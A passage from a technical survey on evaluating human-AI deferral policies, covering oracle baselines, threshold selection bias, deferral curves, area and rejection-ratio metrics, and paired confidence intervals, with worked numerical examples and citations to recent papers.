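The full-information rule is a ceiling only for a given model and a given human. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. A model trained on all the data fits neither group, but one trained together with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A policy with the second model could easily beat the full-information rule applied to the first.

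Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which deferring by the first model's confidence goes wrong:

- The second decision-maker is a specialist. Low confidence sends it cases outside its specialty, where it does worse than the first model.
- Some labels are random. Both parties are then right only by chance on those cases, so every deferral there pays c for nothing.
- The test data differ from the training data. The model's confidence may then no longer match its accuracy.

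The rejection oracle has m(x), the model's true expected reward on each test case. Changes in the data therefore don't mislead it, but specialists and random labels can, because neither can be detected from m(x).

Time is also missing from m(x). Mou and colleagues show that when an expert's reliability drifts, the optimal rule makes the same comparison but uses the expert's current accuracy. If the human's expected reward fell by 0.15 late in a session, deferring B would lose 0.05 instead of gaining 0.10, while deferring D would still gain 0.10. Because its threshold is fixed, the oracle would make the same decision on B throughout the session.

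Information about the human also has to bear on the reward. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that a radiologist may know something the model doesn't without it changing what anyone should do. They used five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. A system sent a fixed share of images for review and then combined the radiologist's reading with the model's belief, instead of handing over the decision entirely. These are the average gains over no review when the system could send 20% of images and every right answer earned 1:

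| How the system chose images | Gain in reward per image |
|---|---|
| Estimated value of the radiologist's reading | 0.164 |
| Model's belief closest to the decision boundary | 0.144 |
| At random | 0.076 |
| Learned deferral | 0.070 |
| Hindsight oracle | 0.200 |

The boundary rule, like a rejection rule, uses only information about the model. A good estimate of what the radiologist would add improved on it by 0.020. But the learned deferral rule also used information about the radiologist, and it did no better than random choice. Including h(x) in a policy is not much use if the policy estimates it badly.

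When Shah and colleagues made a correct negative worth five times as much as a correct positive, without changing the readings, almost all the value of review disappeared. Even the hindsight oracle gained only 0.007. Among the tenth of images on which the model and radiologist disagreed most, review had no estimated value for 97.4%, because the reading would not have changed the best action.

### What the human knows and the policy doesn't

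"Full information" means everything that can be learned from x, but the human may know more. Suppose kind C consists of two equal halves that only a doctor who knows the patients can tell apart. The doctor is right 90% of the time on one half and 10% on the other, and the model is right 60% of the time on both. The doctor's average is still h(x) = 0.50, so the full-information rule leaves all of C to the model. A rule that could tell the halves apart would defer the half where the doctor does better, gaining 0.25 on a tenth of all cases and scoring 0.745 instead of 0.72.

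Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this gap disappears exactly when, for each x, the doctor's private information never changes which party is more likely to be right. Otherwise, no amount of training on x can close the gap, but recording some of that information before the policy decides could close it.

Deferral also wastes information by choosing one party. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a model that has a patient's vital signs and an expert who has the oral medical history, and shows that even an ideal deferral rule can do worse than a system that uses both. In an extreme case, a patient might need treatment exactly when a blood test and a family history are both positive or both negative. If the model has only the test and the doctor has only the history, each may be right half the time. No deferral policy can then do better than 50%, but anyone with both facts would always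 be right.

How much this matters depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues built a classifier that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's. It was right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than their best policy for dividing the work.

### Calibrated confidence is not enough

A policy that asks both parties how sure they are and follows the more confident one, instead of estimating h(x), is not guaranteed to work, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves this for every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no. Any such rule does worse than the least accurate party in some setting, unless it always follows the same party or departs from that party only when another is completely certain.

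Twenty invented cases show how this can happen:

| Number of cases | Model's probability of "yes" | Human's probability of "yes" | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes |

The model and the human are both calibrated. Each gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on 15 cases, of which 12 are "yes", and 0.4 on the other 5, of which 2 are "yes". Each is therefore right on 15 of the 20 cases, or 75%. Whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following the more confident one gives only 12 right answers, or 60%. The model's 0.8 is accurate on average, but not on the cases where the human says 0.4.

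Records of both parties' answers and the outcome on each case would reveal the pattern. A rule that answers "no" whenever the two disagree gets 18 of 20 cases right, or 90%. Peng and colleagues argue that a guarantee requires either data like these or an assumption such as independent errors. The theorem does not apply to the full-information rule, which uses both parties' expected rewards on each case. It does not apply to the rejection oracle either, because choosing the oracle's best threshold requires the human's results. The theorem proves that bad settings exist but does not show that they are common.

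### Luck and the hindsight oracle

A hindsight oracle sees both parties' realised rewards and takes the better one after cost. With rewards of 0 and 1, it defers only when the model was wrong and the human was right. If their errors are independent within each kind of case, its average reward on a case is

$$m(x)+\big(1-m(x)\big)\,h(x)\,(1-c).$$

The rejection oracle averages about 0.83 over the running example, 0.11 more than the full-information rule. On D it scores 0.942, compared with 0.85 for always deferring, because it incurs the deferral penalty only on the attempts that the model happens to fail. No policy that decides before the outcome is known is guaranteed any of that 0.11.

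Even 0.83 depends on the errors being independent. With the same m(x) and h(x), the score could be as low as 0.74 if the human tends to fail whenever the model does, or as high as 0.89 if their failures overlap as little as possible. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, proved the general result for language models whose answers vary from run to run. The models' separate success rates determine the best score from committing to one model in advance, but they only limit the hindsight score to a range. With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, committing to one gives 10%, while the hindsight score is 65% if their successes are independent.

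Chen also measured how much hindsight adds over picking the model with the highest success rate on each question, using 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 models. Assuming independence, hindsight added 0.4 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions.

If the researcher stores only one answer per model, the hindsight score also depends on which answer that happens to be. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that one pair of models could score anywhere from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which answers were stored. That 2.8-point spread is larger than the estimated benefit of choosing the right model in advance, which was 0.58 points.

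The oracles of Jitkrittum and colleagues differ in how much hindsight they use. The one-hot oracle described earlier, which scores answers only as right or wrong, is a hindsight oracle for any deferral cost c between 0 and 1. Their probability oracle also needs the true label, but it compares the two models' probabilities for that label. If both models answer correctly, but the first gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the second gives it 0.90, the probability oracle defers at c = 0.05 while the one-hot oracle does not. A third rule, relative confidence, compares each model's confidence in its own answer and needs no label. However, it still requires running the second model on every case, which removes the saving that deferral is meant to provide.

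A large gap between a policy and a hindsight oracle is therefore hard to interpret. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested policies that choose among eight language models after seeing only the question. An oracle that counted a question as solved if any model got it right beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks. The best policy closed only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. A better policy might close part of the rest, and part may depend on things the question doesn't reveal. Shihab and colleagues place the best possible policy for a given input between the tested policies and the hindsight oracle, but its position on these benchmarks is unknown.

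For a deferral policy, the four rules support different conclusions:

| Rule | Score in the example | If the policy scores higher | If the policy scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-threshold rejection oracle | 0.66 | Its choices reflect where the human helps, in a way that no single threshold on m(x) can. | It may have poor estimates or a badly chosen threshold. Information about the human could still be useful. |
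| Human's average reward at each level of m(x) | 0.69 | It distinguishes cases on which the model does equally well but the human doesn't. | It may estimate the model's reward or the human's average badly, or make poor use of case-by-case information. |
| Full-information rule | 0.72 | This can't happen in expected reward with the same model, human and inputs. Check for luck, leaked outcomes, or a change in one of these. | The gap is the most that better choices of cases could add. |
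| Hindsight oracle | 0.83 | This can't happen on the same recorded rewards, so there is an error in the calculation. | This is normal, and the gap alone doesn't show that the policy could improve. |

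## Choosing the threshold without favouring one side

In the running example, the rejection oracle scores 0.66 because the researcher tries every threshold on the test cases and keeps the best. A hospital, however, has to pick a threshold from past cases and apply it to patients it hasn't seen yet. Researchers use "best threshold" for both, but the score shows what a user could get only if the threshold was chosen on separate data. If it was chosen on the test data, the score is an upper reference, because no other threshold would have scored higher on those cases.

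*Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of AI alignment failures, reports separate results for an "oracle" threshold and a deployable one. The oracle threshold is chosen to give the highest F1 (a score that combines the accuracy of the alarms with the share of failures caught) on the same items it is scored on, and its median F1 is 0.849. The deployable threshold is cross-validated, meaning it is chosen on one half of the items and scored on the other. It failed on 10 of 31 benchmarks, in some cases doing no better than flagging every item. An oracle threshold can't do worse than flagging every item, since that is one of the options it is chosen from.

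### Choose, freeze, test

1. Split the cases into a selection set and a test set, keeping related cases (such as scans from one patient) together.
2. Fix the list of thresholds to try, called the grid, before looking at any results. Include "never defer" and "always defer".
3. Score each threshold on the selection set with the deferral cost that the test will use, and pick the highest.
4. Freeze the threshold, the model and the prompt.
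5. Score the frozen policy on the test set once.
6. Label the result, for example "threshold chosen on 700 separate cases" or "best threshold on the test set".

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) split each dataset in their benchmark of deferral methods into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They choose their own method's threshold by its team accuracy on the validation data. Their plots show each method's actual test score as a large marker and its scores at other thresholds as a curve. One weakness is that the validation sets can be small. The smallest dataset has about 1,000 cases, so about 100 are available for choosing a threshold, and an accuracy near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.05 on 100 cases.

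Step 3 should also use the score that the test reports. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) picks its threshold by how well the deferred pixels match the model's errors. This is reasonable if the human is always right, but it counts errors on kinds C and D equally, although deferring helps only on D. Changing the score can also move the threshold by itself. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) note that for calibrated probabilities, accuracy is highest when the cutoff between "yes" and "no" is 0.5, while the cutoff that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. If the highest F1 were 0.849, the cutoff would be about 0.42. The oracle thresholds in *Just Ask Jev* have medians between 0.35 and 0.40. Much of their distance from 0.5 could therefore come from using F1 rather than from poorly calibrated scores.

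### How much too good the winner looks

If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors of the same size, the highest score will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. For a success rate of 0.70 measured on 1,000 cases, that is 0.022, enough to look like a real improvement. The excess is 0.56 standard errors with two settings and 2.51 with a hundred.

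Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study this bias in experiments that compare treatments. They separate two errors that are easy to confuse. If t̂ is the threshold with the highest measured value, t* is the truly best one, V̂ is a measured value and V is a true one, then

$$\big[\hat V(\hat t)-V(\hat t)\big]-\big[\hat V(\hat t)-V(t^{*})\big]=V(t^{*})-V(\hat t).$$

The first bracket is how far the measured score overstates the reward the chosen threshold will give. The second is how far it overstates the best reward any threshold could give. The right-hand side is the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the wrong threshold.

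Suppose a researcher chooses the threshold using 200 cases from the running example, 40 of each kind, with one recorded result from each party. Even if the researcher knows m(x) exactly, the highest measured score among the five possible rules averages about 0.671, although the true maximum is 0.66. In more than a third of such samples, noise makes never deferring look best, so the chosen thresholds would average only about 0.655 on new cases. The three quantities in the equation are therefore 0.016 (0.671 − 0.655), 0.011 (0.671 − 0.66) and 0.005 (0.66 − 0.655). With 1,000 cases, the highest measured score averages about 0.663.

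If the five rules were equally good and had independent errors, the highest measured score would be about 0.03 too high on 200 cases, not 0.011. The bias is smaller partly because some rules are clearly worse than others, and partly because all the rules are scored on the same cases. For example, thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to the same decision on almost every case, so a lucky sample raises both scores together, and choosing the higher one adds little bias.

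Choosing a threshold and evaluating it on the same data can still overstate its performance substantially in real data. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, treated the records of 44,503 people as a complete population and drew 1,000 simulated studies of each of several sizes from it. Each study chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of depressed people it flags) and specificity (the share of others it clears). With 100 participants, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the studies found the population's best cutoff, which was 8. Studies of this size overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 points for studies with 200 participants, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. When every study used a cutoff of 8 from the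 start, the average error was never more than 0.8 points. Only about a tenth of the people had depression, so a study of 100 had about ten cases from which to estimate sensitivity. A deferral study has the same problem if the human's advantage is concentrated in a few cases.

A researcher who has already chosen a threshold on the test data can estimate the bias by resampling, provided that each resample repeats the whole choice:

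1. Draw n cases from the test set with replacement.
2. Find the best threshold, t_b, in that resample, using the original grid and rule.
3. Subtract that threshold's value on the original test set, V̂(t_b), from its value in the resample, V̂_b(t_b).
4. Repeat B times and average the differences:

$$\widehat{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[\hat V_b(t_b)-\hat V(t_b)\Big].$$

Subtracting this average from the reported score gives a corrected score. Resampling with the winning threshold held fixed would miss the bias, because it leaves out the choice among candidate thresholds.

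Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, measured how that mistake affects comparisons with a fixed baseline. In simulations of medical risk scores, the 95% confidence interval contained the true difference 94% of the time with one candidate but only 70% with a hundred. When there was no real advantage, about 30% of the analyses with a hundred candidates wrongly showed one, instead of the intended 2.5%. More data didn't solve the problem, because the bias shrank only as fast as the standard error. Repeating the choice in every resample, with the baseline held fixed, raised coverage to about 92%. Karim's candidates were separate models of similar quality, so the effect should usually be smaller for a threshold sweep.

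Correcting the score has a drawback too, since it makes the estimate noisier. Berman and colleagues found no method that was best in every case. The uncorrected score did best when one option was far ahead. When the options were nearly tied, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses an option on one part of the data and scores it on another. Bailo's repeated split-half check on the Doom data is similar to cross-fitting.

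### Which side may use the test results

When a new policy meets a threshold baseline, the meaning of the result depends on how each side got its settings:

| Baseline's threshold | New policy's threshold | If the new policy wins | If the new policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the test set | Fixed in advance | Convincing, because the baseline had the advantage. | Hard to interpret. The baseline may have won through hindsight. |
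| Fixed in advance | Best on the test set | Hard to interpret. The policy may have won through hindsight. | Convincing, because the policy had the advantage. |
| Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | The policy would probably do better in use. | The baseline would probably do better in use. |
| Best on the test set | Best on the test set | The policy has the higher upper reference, but may have had more settings to choose from. | The baseline has the higher upper reference, with the same caution. |

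The best-threshold rejection oracle belongs in the first row if the new policy's threshold was fixed beforehand. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, give their human baseline a similar advantage. They choose their method's main setting on 700 separate cases, but pick the most accurate expert in hindsight as the human baseline. Beating that expert would be stronger evidence than beating one chosen beforehand.

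A study can use the same split for both sides and still favour one of them. A coarse grid of thresholds can easily weaken a baseline by accident, especially when the model is overconfident. The overconfident model described earlier has scores that all lie between 0.80 and 0.99, so a grid with steps of 0.2 gives only two different rules. Every threshold up to 0.8 defers nothing, and 1.0 defers everything. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* avoids this problem by setting thresholds at percentiles of the scores. With thresholds 20 percentiles apart, the sweep would include the rule that scores 0.66.

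A finer grid also gives a method more settings to try, and so more chances to score well by luck. Muric and Minton use two thresholds, with humans reviewing everything in between, and try 30 values of each. That gives 900 combinations, whereas a single threshold covering the same range at the same spacing would have 59 values. Many of the combinations are nearly identical, but a researcher who picks the best one on the test data should still expect more bias from the larger search.

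Tuning can be unequal even when it doesn't use the test set. Mozannar and colleagues trained all the methods with the same learning rate and number of epochs, but tuned an additional setting only for their own method and one competitor. They used validation data for this, so it didn't directly inflate the test scores, but it gave those two methods an extra opportunity to improve. A baseline that simply thresholds the model's confidence still scored higher than their method in five of the nine tests on realistic data, by 0.001 to 0.010. Those losses are harder to dismiss because the extra tuning favored their method.

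One method can also look more careful than another only because its threshold is stricter. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compared people with a model at predicting whether an online conversation would end in a personal attack. People raised less than half as many false alarms, even though they raised alarms at a lower estimated probability of an attack (0.61 on average, against 0.72 for the model). A stricter threshold therefore doesn't explain the difference; people were better at recognising tension that would pass. A study without a check like this should try to adjust the threshold baseline to match the other method's false-alarm rate.

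Choosing among several deferral policies after the test has the same effect as choosing among several thresholds. If a researcher tests five policies and reports the best against one baseline, the comparison needs a correction for five attempts. The same problem can occur within a single curve if the researcher picks whichever version of a method does best at each deferral rate. Soen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the scoring model and its training settings fixed along each curve.

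### The Global Best baseline

Global Best, the fixed-policy baseline in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, gets most of this right because the researchers choose its policy on separate data. In the first experiment, they choose a policy separately for each deferral cost, from candidates that combine the deferral rules described earlier with 20 ways of displaying the AI's confidence and two ways of weighting the human's answer.

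A baseline chosen without the test data may not be the candidate that scores best on it. When the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy on an art-classification task to about 60% and removed the penalty for asking the human, Global Best scored 0.615. Always asking the human, with the AI's advice shown unchanged, scored 0.618, although that policy was among Global Best's own candidates. The two versions of the new method scored 0.617 and 0.616, above Global Best but below what it would have scored if chosen on the test data. These differences are small enough to be chance, but which method appears better depends on how the baseline was chosen.

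On a sarcasm-detection task with the original AI, the neural-network version of the new method scored 0.806 when human help was free, and Global Best scored 0.792. The network may have scored higher because it uses the AI's exact confidence, the human's initial confidence, and whether the human and the AI agree, while Global Best's thresholds use only the AI's confidence in steps of 0.2. Rerunning Global Best with a finer grid would show how much of the lead comes from the coarse steps.

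The chest X-ray experiment is less favorable to the baseline. Global Best has no confidence thresholds there. It picks one of three arrangements (the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's assessment) and applies it to two different conditions, airspace opacity and an abnormality of the heart region. The new method can treat each condition, and each image, differently. The published scores make it possible to work out what a baseline with one choice per condition could have achieved. These are averages over the two conditions:

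| Deferral cost | New method | Global Best, one choice for both conditions | Better of AI alone and AI-assisted radiologist for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.782 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| 0.02 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
| 0.05 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.745 |
| 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |

Allowing one choice per condition removes about half of the new method's lead at a cost of zero and most of it at a cost of 0.02. At 0.05, the baseline moves ahead. The choices in the last column were made using the test results, which favours the baseline, so the new method's remaining leads are more convincing and its loss at 0.05 is hard to interpret. With only 65 test X-rays, all of these gaps are too small to show which method is better.

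### When the best threshold moves

A frozen threshold can become wrong when the mix of cases changes, even if the model and the human stay the same. Suppose kind E becomes twice as common as each of the other kinds in the running example. Deferring everything except A was the best threshold rule before, but it now scores 0.575, while never deferring scores 0.592. The right decision on each kind hasn't changed, and the full-information rule still defers B and D. But a threshold on m(x) that defers B also has to defer E, so whether it is worth using depends on how common each kind is. If the human were equally good at everything, the best threshold would stay at k − c whatever the mix.

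A small change in the cost c can have the same effect. Deferring everything except A beats never deferring only while c is below 0.0625. At c = 0.07, it scores 0.644, compared with 0.65 for never deferring.

The Global Best results on the sarcasm task show both kinds of movement. These are the shares of cases that the chosen policy sends to the human:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
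|---|---|---|---|
| 77.6% | 22.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 73.7% | 53.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 63.1% | 79.7% | 27.2% | 0% |

If a new policy can adapt to a new cost, the baseline should be able to as well. The researcher can do this without new data by subtracting the new cost from the recorded results in the selection set and choosing the threshold again. If the mix of cases changes, the researcher needs to either reweight the old cases or collect some new labels. *Just Ask Jev* found that ten labelled items from a benchmark were enough to close most of the gap left by a poorly placed threshold, though it measured detection rather than deferral.

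A study should also specify whether it held the threshold or the deferral rate fixed. If the test cases are harder than the selection cases, a fixed threshold sends more of them to the human. A fixed rate keeps the human's workload the same but moves the threshold. Soen and colleagues fix the rate by sorting the test cases by score and deferring the first k. This needs no test labels, but it needs all the cases at once, so it doesn't work for a live system that has to decide before later cases arrive.

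When deferred cases wait in a queue, the best threshold depends on the queue's length. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore learns a separate threshold for each queue length and compares these with an oracle's. For a small language model, the learned thresholds were within 0.09 of the oracle's halfway through the run. With a more accurate model, the learned decisions differed more from the oracle's. The system initially deferred less often, so it collected only 2,649 expert labels on grade-school mathematics, compared with 9,901 for the weaker model, and it remained too cautious. A baseline with a fixed threshold would be at a disadvantage here, so a fair comparison would let the baseline's threshold vary with the queue too.

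## Drawing the sweep and comparing policies

A frozen threshold gives one score at one deferral rate. Running the same rule at many thresholds gives a curve, and the usual chart plots it as value (after the deferral cost) against the share of cases deferred. Jitkrittum and colleagues call this a deferral curve, although they plot error, so lower is better on their charts. These are the points for the running example:

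| Cases deferred | Random deferral | Rejection oracle | Full-information rule | Model's success rate on the cases the rejection oracle keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.648 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.646 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.644 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.642 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | – |

All three value curves start at model-only and end at human-only. The full-information rule normally defers only B and D. To draw a curve for it, the researcher makes it defer a fixed share of cases, starting with those that gain most from deferral: D, then B, then A, then C and E. The rejection oracle is below random deferral at 20%, 40% and 60%, and above it at 80%.

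If a policy's threshold is fixed in advance, the point for that threshold should also be marked on the policy's curve, as in the plots of Mozannar and colleagues. Otherwise a reader will look at the peak, which the policy may never reach in use.

### The horizontal axis

The axis should show the actual deferral rate, not the threshold. The overconfident model described earlier ranks the cases exactly as the rejection oracle does, so the two have the same curve when plotted against the deferral rate. Plotting against the threshold makes them look like different rules, because at a threshold of 0.85 the model defers only E and scores 0.62, while the oracle defers everything except A and scores 0.66.

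The intended deferral rate is also unsuitable for comparing policies, because the actual rate can differ from it. Piatrashyn and colleagues aimed for five large-model calls per episode, but in the household tasks with Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, the perplexity rule made about 3.6 and random deferral 3.7. They had calibrated on the small model's scores alone, and the scores on later steps change once the large model takes some steps. They plot success against the actual number of calls and against cost in dollars.

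Plotting cost on the horizontal axis also moves the curve's endpoints. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr et al., 2025) gives the example of a small model that costs 20% as much to run as a large one. Because the small model runs first on every request, deferring everything costs 1.2 times as much as using the large model alone. The large model alone therefore needs its own point on the chart, to the left of the curve's right end.

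### Ties

C and D have the same m(x), so the rejection oracle can't order them. At a 40% deferral rate, it has to defer E and half the cases from C and D. If the software breaks ties by position in the file, the chart shows 0.67 at that point when D comes first and 0.59 when C comes first. The right value is 0.63, the average over random tie-breaking, which also lies on a straight line between the 20% and 60% points. Ties matter a lot for language models that state their confidence in round numbers, since hundreds of cases may share a score of 0.9.

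Two settings can also tie for the best score. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which passes the least confident items along a chain of up to three models, breaks ties by choosing the setting with the lowest deferral rates. That's a sensible default because it uses the next model less without lowering the score. The paper also reports both the best score on its grid of 36 settings and a cross-fitted score, which never differ by more than 0.52 percentage points. For one type of hallucination, every deferral rate above zero at the first stage lowered the score.

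### Accuracy on the kept cases

Accuracy on kept cases, shown in the last column of the table, rises steadily from 0.65 to 0.95 as the rejection oracle defers more cases, while the team's value alternately rises and falls. That column alone would therefore make every deferral look like an improvement. It leaves out the results on deferred cases, so a policy can always raise it by giving its hard cases to someone who does even worse on them.

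Research on models that may decline to answer has the same problem in a milder form. The standard summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate on the cases the model answers over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives 20 answers, ranked from most to least confident, and one is wrong. Moving the mistake from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.05, while moving it from 19th to 20th lowers it by less than 0.003.

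Their replacement divides the number of errors on kept cases by the number of all cases. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. In the example with 20 answers, moving the mistake down one place always lowers AUGRC by 0.0025, wherever it starts. If a is the model's accuracy and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

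When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three differed between the two measures on five of the datasets. In one comparison on small photographs, AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking. The main cause was a handful of high-confidence errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

The stability of the rankings was checked by comparing methods across 500 resampled test sets with a significance test. This check is weaker than it looks, because a researcher can make almost any difference significant by drawing more resamples. A confidence interval for the difference between methods would be better.

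AUGRC is a good measure of the model's confidence score, but it can't show whether deferring to a fallible human helps. Its generalized risk equals 1 − V when the human is always right and costs nothing.

### The area under the deferral curve

Averaging value over all deferral rates gives the area under the deferral curve. Using straight lines between the points in the table, the area is 0.639 for the rejection oracle, 0.645 for random deferral and 0.687 for the full-information rule. The rejection oracle has a higher peak than random deferral (0.66 against 0.65) but a smaller area, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by peak or by area.

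The curve's peak is the better summary for someone who can choose the deferral rate freely. The area under the curve suits someone who has no idea what rate they will be allowed, which is rare. A hospital that can review at most 20% of scans should ignore most of the curve. Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area when some of the range is irrelevant.

Raw areas also aren't comparable between studies. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) points out that they depend on how good the two decision-makers are. If the human in the running example improved by 0.10 on every kind of case, the area for random deferral would rise from 0.645 to 0.695 without any better choice of cases. One remedy is to report the share of the gap between random deferral and the full-information rule that a policy closes:

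$$\frac{A_{\text{policy}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{random}}}=\frac{0.639-0.645}{0.687-0.645}\approx-0.14.$$

A score of 1 means a policy matches the full-information rule, and 0 means it matches random deferral. The rejection oracle scores −0.14, which is worse than random. The measure fails when the gap between the full-information rule and random deferral is small. If the human beats the model by the same amount on every case, no choice of cases is better than any other, and the formula divides zero by zero. The score also depends heavily on the range of deferral rates. The rejection oracle scores −0.40 over rates from 0% to 40% and +0.29 over rates from 60% to 100%.

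### The prediction-rejection ratio

Papers on uncertainty in language models often report a similar-looking number, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

These curves show how answer quality changes as the model rejects more answers. The oracle rejects every wrong answer before any right one. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) replaces each rejected answer with a correct one, so even random rejection improves the result, along a sloping straight line. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) instead drop the rejected answers and average the quality of the rest, so random rejection gives a flat line. Piatrashyn and colleagues also stop the curve at 50% rejection, because rejecting nearly everything can make quality look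 artificially high.

These choices change the number considerably. Ranking the cases in the running example by m(x), the best ranking anyone could have before seeing the outcomes, gives the following:

| Version | PRR |
|---|---|
| Correct answers replace rejected ones | 0.53 |
| Rejected answers dropped | 0.63 |
| Rejected answers dropped, curve stopped at 50% | 0.43 |

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes that the ratio also depends on the measure of quality. More importantly, no version of the ratio uses h(x). In the example, the ranking that scores a respectable 0.53 closes −0.14 of the gap once deferred cases actually go to the human.

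PRR can therefore mislead someone choosing a deferral signal. Piatrashyn and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.424 for mean token entropy (the model's average uncertainty about each next word) and 0.399 for perplexity, using steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled right or wrong. Yet perplexity gave the best results overall when the large model took over the uncertain steps.

### An area over costs

Danesh and colleagues use a different area in YRC-Bench, their benchmark of novice and expert agents. They plot a policy's average return against the penalty for using the expert's help, at six evenly spaced penalties, and take the area under those points.

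Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that a point on the deferral curve becomes a line on the cost chart. For example, deferring everything except A scores 0.70 before costs at a deferral rate of 80%, so its value at cost c is 0.70 − 0.8c. If the best deferral rate can be chosen at each cost, a rule's curve follows whichever of its lines is highest. Averaged over costs between 0 and 0.10, the value is 0.666 for the rejection oracle, 0.658 for random deferral and 0.72 for the full-information rule. The rejection oracle now beats random deferral and closes 12% of the gap. It can't do worse than random deferral, because it can also never defer or always defer, and random deferral needs only those two choices.

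To get error bars, Danesh and colleagues draw 256 of a policy's 1,600 episodes at each price, compute the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of these areas reflects samples of 256 episodes, so it is more than twice the standard error of an area computed from all 1,600. They also resample each policy separately and give no interval for the difference between two policies.

Their upper reference is the policy described earlier, trained with reinforcement learning on the test tasks. They decided against asking people when the novice should get help, because people find it hard to tell when an AI agent needs it. The trained policy is a practical target but not a true upper bound, because its score depends on how well the training went and on what the policy can observe. In 15 of the 19 environments, it did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal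 signals.

Random deferral, with its probability chosen on simulated test conditions, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Counts of first places are weak evidence, because if all 23 methods were equally good and chance picked each winner, we would expect about one method to win three or more environments.

### Intervals for the difference

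Two policies tested on the same cases usually agree on most of them, and wherever they agree their recorded rewards are identical. A paired interval takes advantage of this:

1. For each case, subtract one policy's reward from the other's, after costs.
2. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

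On 1,000 cases from the running example, the policy that defers B and D leads model-only by 0.07, with a paired interval of about ±0.02. Treating the two scores as coming from separate samples would widen the interval to ±0.04.

The researcher should draw whole groups of related cases, such as all of a patient's scans, rather than single cases. The people who handle deferred cases should also be drawn with replacement, because their accuracy varies. If five people share that work and individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05, their average has a standard error of 0.022 as an estimate for similar staff, however many cases they handle. At a 40% deferral rate, this contributes a standard error of 0.009 to the policy's value, which widens the interval from ±0.02 to nearly ±0.03. A hospital that cares only about the five people it employs can skip drawing people. This step also matters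 less in a comparison with random deferral at the same rate, because a generally better group of people raises both scores.

Error bars from repeated training don't include the uncertainty from using one particular test set. Soen and colleagues, for example, plot the mean of 11 training runs with a band of one standard deviation, which shows how much a single run can vary. The standard error of the mean is less than a third as wide.

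### How many cases a comparison needs

If δ is the true difference between two policies and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences, a study has an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% level with about

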